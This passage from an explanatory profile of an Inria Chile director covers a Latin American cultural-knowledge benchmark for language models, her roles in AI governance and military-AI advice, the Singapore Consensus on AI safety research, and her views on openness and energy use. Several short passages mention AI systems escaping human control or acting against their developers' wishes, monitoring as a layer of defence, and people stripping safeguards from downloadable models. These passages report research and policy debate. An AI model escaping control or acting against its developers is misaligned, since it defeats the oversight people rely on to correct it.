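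Researchers from Inria's French centres and Chilean universities coordinate both, and Sánchez-Pi is not one of them. The programme is also much older than the Binational Center and has funded 39 Chilean partnerships since 2012. Ten teams were active in 2026, as in 2025 and the record year of 2022, so the new Center has so far kept the programme at its peak size without enlarging it.

### Do language models know Latin America?

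On 30 September 2026 the centre presented LLACA, a Franco-Chilean initiative to test and improve what large language models know about society and culture. The most detailed related work is LatamQA, a benchmark that the Binational Center partly funded. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) built it in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. It has 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 Latin American countries, such as which Mexican state is home to the *memela*, a traditional dish, and what a *machi*, or healer, does in Mapuche culture.

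They began with Wikipedia's categories, such as "Culture of Chile", and collected the articles underneath. A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, which left 154,000 articles. The researchers then labelled 500 by hand and trained a classifier on them to pick out those with real cultural content. A language model wrote a question, a correct answer and several wrong ones from each remaining article. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

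| Model | Brazil, in Portuguese | Spanish-speaking Latin America, in Spanish | Spain, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| Mistral-large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| PatagonIA | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.9 |
| LatamGPT | 28.0 | 48.3 | 37.8 |

Nearly every model scored higher on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. The gap was about ten points for Qwen2.5-14B but only two for Mistral-large, so a better model may close most of it. However, the two regions had different questions, and those about Spain could have been easier.

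Neither regional model showed a clear benefit from its specialisation. PatagonIA, built for Chilean Spanish, scored about the same as GPT-4.1-mini. LatamGPT, which had extra training on text from across the region, came last by a wide margin. It followed the multiple-choice format only 73% of the time, which partly explains its low score, but it also did poorly on the questions it answered.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that models do better in the local language than in English. For Spanish-speaking Latin America, their scores support this for all ten models they tested. For Brazil, it holds for only six, while Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and LatamGPT did slightly or clearly better in English.

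A larger weakness is that every question comes from Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on. A high score may only show that a model has memorised it, and the test omits customs that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The researchers accept that multiple-choice questions cannot capture a culture and suggest involving people directly in writing the next set. Martí is one of the paper's nine authors. Sánchez-Pi is not, so at most she directed the organisations that helped fund it. The centre scheduled a regional datathon on the same subject for 3 October 2026.

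## What part does she play in AI governance, and what has she argued?

Outside Inria, Sánchez-Pi advises international bodies on AI policy, speaks at their meetings and has served on the board of Chile's technology industry association. None of these roles lets her make rules. Some have led to published work, while others are only listed in her profiles.

| Body | What it does | Her part | Is it current? |
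|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | UN agency for education, science and culture, whose members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 | Spoke at forums in 2022 and 2023; one profile puts her in an expert group | Unclear |
| World Economic Forum | Foundation that brings together business and political leaders, best known for its Davos meeting | Member of an unnamed expert group | Listed in 2025 |
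| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Links governments and experts for joint AI projects | Joined an AI safety working group at a workshop in May 2024 | Listed in 2025 |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) | Drew up guidance on military AI | Expert adviser from March 2024 | Probably finished, since the main report came out in September 2025 |
| ACTI | Represents technology companies in Chile | Elected to the board twice | Second term was due to end in 2025 |

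The profiles differ on her roles at UNESCO and GPAI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies lists her as a member of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Economic Forum, and says she collaborates with GPAI. According to her United Nations biography, she works with UNESCO and belongs to expert groups at the World Economic Forum and GPAI. Neither profile names the groups or gives dates.

HCSS's looser wording about GPAI is probably safer. Member countries appointed GPAI's experts, and Chile attended the May 2024 workshop as a guest, according to Inria Chile's *Chile participates in global Artificial Intelligence meeting* (2024). Inria ran one of GPAI's two expert support centres and co-organised the workshop, which probably explains her invitation.

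In 2023, ACTI's members re-elected her to its 11-person board for a second two-year term, choosing five directors from eight candidates, according to Inria Chile. HCSS calls her the association's vice president, but neither Inria Chile nor the United Nations mentions that office. She may have held it for part of her time on the board. Her ACTI role differs from her others because the association represents companies that AI laws would regulate. Her fellow directors in 2023 included managers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

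The United Nations almost certainly published her biography because she spoke at one of its conferences. The *Conference Programme* lists her on a panel on 16 October 2025, the first day of a three-day meeting on open science in Tokyo. She represented Inria and the Binational Center, and the biography does not show that she holds a UN post.

### Advising on military AI

The Dutch government launched GC REAIM in 2023, with HCSS as its secretariat. In its final report, the commission called for a legally binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It also made softer recommendations, such as national policies on testing and training, a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts.

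Inria Chile's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) misleadingly singles out Sánchez-Pi's contribution "among the Commissioners". She belonged to GC REAIM's Expert Advisory Group, which was separate from the chair and 17 commissioners. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) makes only the chair and commissioners responsible for its conclusions. GC REAIM also thanks three advisers by name for sustained help with drafting, and she is not one of them.

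Her clearest contribution is *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, a paper in the commission's series that she wrote with Edson Prestes and Maria Vanina Martinez, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*. The title fits her view that research institutes such as Inria should help shape the standards and definitions governments use.

At the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, she argued that the most urgent security challenge now goes beyond physical force to "cognitive warfare", which targets people's judgement. An attacker might use personal data to find out what a group of voters fears, then send them false stories that play on those fears. AI can automate such attacks, but it can also help defenders detect unusual activity and protect their networks. The danger is plausible, but Inria Chile's summary of her talk gives no evidence for ranking it so high in a year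 when conventional weapons killed many people in several wars.

### The Singapore Consensus

Sánchez-Pi is listed as a co-author of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj et al., 2025). This research agenda came out of a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed which safety problems researchers should work on. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several governments' AI safety institutes.

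The agenda covers technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and software agents that can do many kinds of task. It leaves out research on policy. The 2025 Consensus sorts the work into three areas:

- **Development** is about building systems that people can trust. Researchers specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify that it does so.
- **Assessment** is about finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, more precise and repeatable measurements, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
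- **Control** is about what happens after release. It includes monitoring systems and stepping in when they misbehave, as well as helping society to adapt.

This division is meant to provide defence in depth, in which each layer of protection may catch what the others miss. For example, a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon. Its developers can train it to refuse such requests. Testers can measure how much help it gives to someone who gets past the refusals. Once the chatbot is in use, a monitoring system can look for people trying to make such a weapon. Each layer can fail, but an attacker would have to get past all three.

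The document also argues that rivals have good reason to share some of this research, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information, because an accident at one company hurts the whole industry. Sharing a method for measuring risk is easier than sharing a test result that reveals what a company's unreleased model can do.

Assessment is the area closest to Sánchez-Pi's own work, since her thesis was about evaluating context-aware systems. Two months before the meeting, she had announced the Binational Center's evaluation project with INESIA. Agnes Delaborde of INESIA also contributed to the Consensus.

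But her name on the document does not show which passages she wrote, if any. An eight-person committee, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft before the meeting and revised it over several rounds of comments from participants. Many of the co-authors probably only commented. The co-authors contributed as individuals, so the text does not commit Inria to anything. Co-authorship also does not show how she weighs each risk. For example, the agenda includes research on AI systems that escape human control, but someone could support that research while thinking such an escape very unlikely.

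She is not among the contributors to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which followed a meeting on 18–19 May 2026. Inria's only listed contributor is Fabien Le Voyer. The new edition makes society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth area, rather than part of control as before, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

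### Openness and Latin America

Her own arguments come mostly from talks and interviews that Inria Chile has summarised. She argues most persistently that Latin America has talented researchers but lacks the means to use them fully. According to Inria Chile, she blamed poor infrastructure and too little investment from companies and governments in a radio interview in January 2022. She made a related point about wasted talent the next month in *The world needs science, and science needs women and girls* (2022), a letter to the Chilean newspaper *El Mostrador*. She wrote that women made up only one in five AI professionals worldwide and 5% of people in information and communications technology in Chile.

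That December, at a UNESCO forum in Prague, she warned that AI could speed up progress in Latin America but could also deepen its social divide. She proposes that countries pool their resources. According to Inria Chile's *International Cooperation for Public Interest AI* (2025), she said at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the Binational Center would connect the two countries' talent, computing power, software and data to develop AI "for the common good". The phrase is vague, but her examples include reducing inequality and solving regional problems with AI that local institutions can afford to run.

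She gave the fullest version of the argument in Tokyo, which Inria Chile's *Bridging the AI Capacity Gap through Open Science and Open Source* (2025) sets out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI advanced quickly in part because researchers published their results, data and code.
2. A paper without its code is only a recipe. Other researchers cannot reproduce the work, so open science requires open-source software.
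3. Openness is still not enough, because many institutions lack the computers or skilled people to use what others publish.
4. Countries therefore need to share resources as well, and researchers need to develop methods that run on ordinary machines.

The third step is the most useful, because people who argue for open AI often overlook that publishing a model doesn't give everyone access to it. A university gains little from a free model if it lacks the computers to run it.

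Her claim that closed science leads to a lack of innovation, and that the results were already visible, was weaker. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Years of open research did help the closed companies get started, which fits the first step of her argument, but this doesn't show that secrecy has slowed them down since.

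She acknowledged that openness also has risks. For example, a biodiversity study that publishes the locations of rare animals could help poachers find them. For AI models, she proposed documenting their known flaws and possible misuses. This would help well-meaning beginners but do little to stop people who intend harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues link downloadable models to many incidents of misuse and note that people can remove the models' safeguards fairly easily. They call for stronger measures, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and, before release, testing how a model behaves after someone deliberately retrains it to do harm.

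### Safety checks and binding rules

In Prague, Sánchez-Pi also argued that developers should build ethical evaluation into every stage of machine learning instead of adding it at the end. Inria Chile quotes her calling for more formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property. She wanted ethical checks in popular open-source tools such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that came out of Inria, because many of its users are not specialists and would benefit most from automatic limits.

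Part of this is practical, since a library could, for instance, warn its users when a model makes far more mistakes about one group of people than another. Formal verification is much harder, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is proving. Researchers can prove that a small neural network will give the same answer when an image changes very slightly, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of "ethical", and today's large language models are far too big for proofs about their behaviour in general.

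At a regional forum on AI ethics in Santiago in October 2023, she said that Chile urgently needed a personal data law and was relying on the European Union's rules in the meantime. Inria Chile (2023) also quotes a fellow panellist, Rodrigo Durán of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. He shared her concern about public trust in AI but warned that politicians tend to respond to distrust with regulation and did not fully understand what they were regulating. Chile's Congress passed a new data protection law in 2024. The government also proposed an AI bill that year, but Sánchez-Pi took no position on it in the later talks described here.

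By October 2025 she was calling for binding global rules. In Tokyo she proposed "red lines" for both the uses and the behaviour of AI, and named autonomous cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. Her proposal goes well beyond GC REAIM, which had asked for a binding agreement only on nuclear weapons. Her red lines are also hard to combine with her case for openness, because a government can order a company to shut down a service used for mass surveillance, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

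Most of her examples are of things people might do with AI. Autonomous cyberattacks come closest to the worry that advanced systems might act against their developers' wishes, but she did not discuss that possibility in Tokyo, so it is hard to tell how seriously she takes it.

### Green AI and the electricity forecast

Sánchez-Pi uses "Green AI" to mean reducing the environmental damage that AI itself causes. She distinguishes this from using AI to study the climate, as OcéanIA does. She discussed environmentally friendly AI in a Radio Duna interview that Inria Chile published in July 2021. Two years later, in Santiago, she described GreenAI, a project that aimed to cut AI's carbon footprint.

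In Tokyo she used the related term "Frugal AI" for research that achieves a lot with little data, energy and computing power. A frugal laboratory might adapt an existing model instead of training a new one, or use a small model where a large one would add little. These choices would help with both of her main concerns, since a model that needs less electricity is also cheaper for a Latin American university to run. The usual objection is that people may use a technology more when it gets cheaper, which can cancel out the saving.

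Her most striking claim about energy was that digital technologies would account for "almost half" of electricity use by 2030. She made it in an interview on CNN Chile's programme *Futuro 360*, and Inria Chile's headline changed it to "half of electricity use". Inria Chile's write-up gives neither a broadcast date nor a source for the forecast. She discussed OcéanIA, which started in November 2020, and the write-up dates from May 2023 at the latest, so the interview probably took place between those dates.

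The figure probably goes back to *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei. They projected that communication technology would use 8% of the world's electricity in 2030 in the best case, 21% in the expected case and 51% in the worst case. If this was her source, she presented the worst case as the forecast.

It now looks far too high. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is about 3% of the nearly 30,000 terawatt-hours the world already uses each year. Digital technology also includes phone networks, computers and televisions, but for it to reach half of the world's electricity use,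 these other parts would have to use around 14,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than China now uses for all purposes.

She was right that AI's energy use would become a serious problem. In the same projection, energy consumption at data centres doubles by 2030, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.
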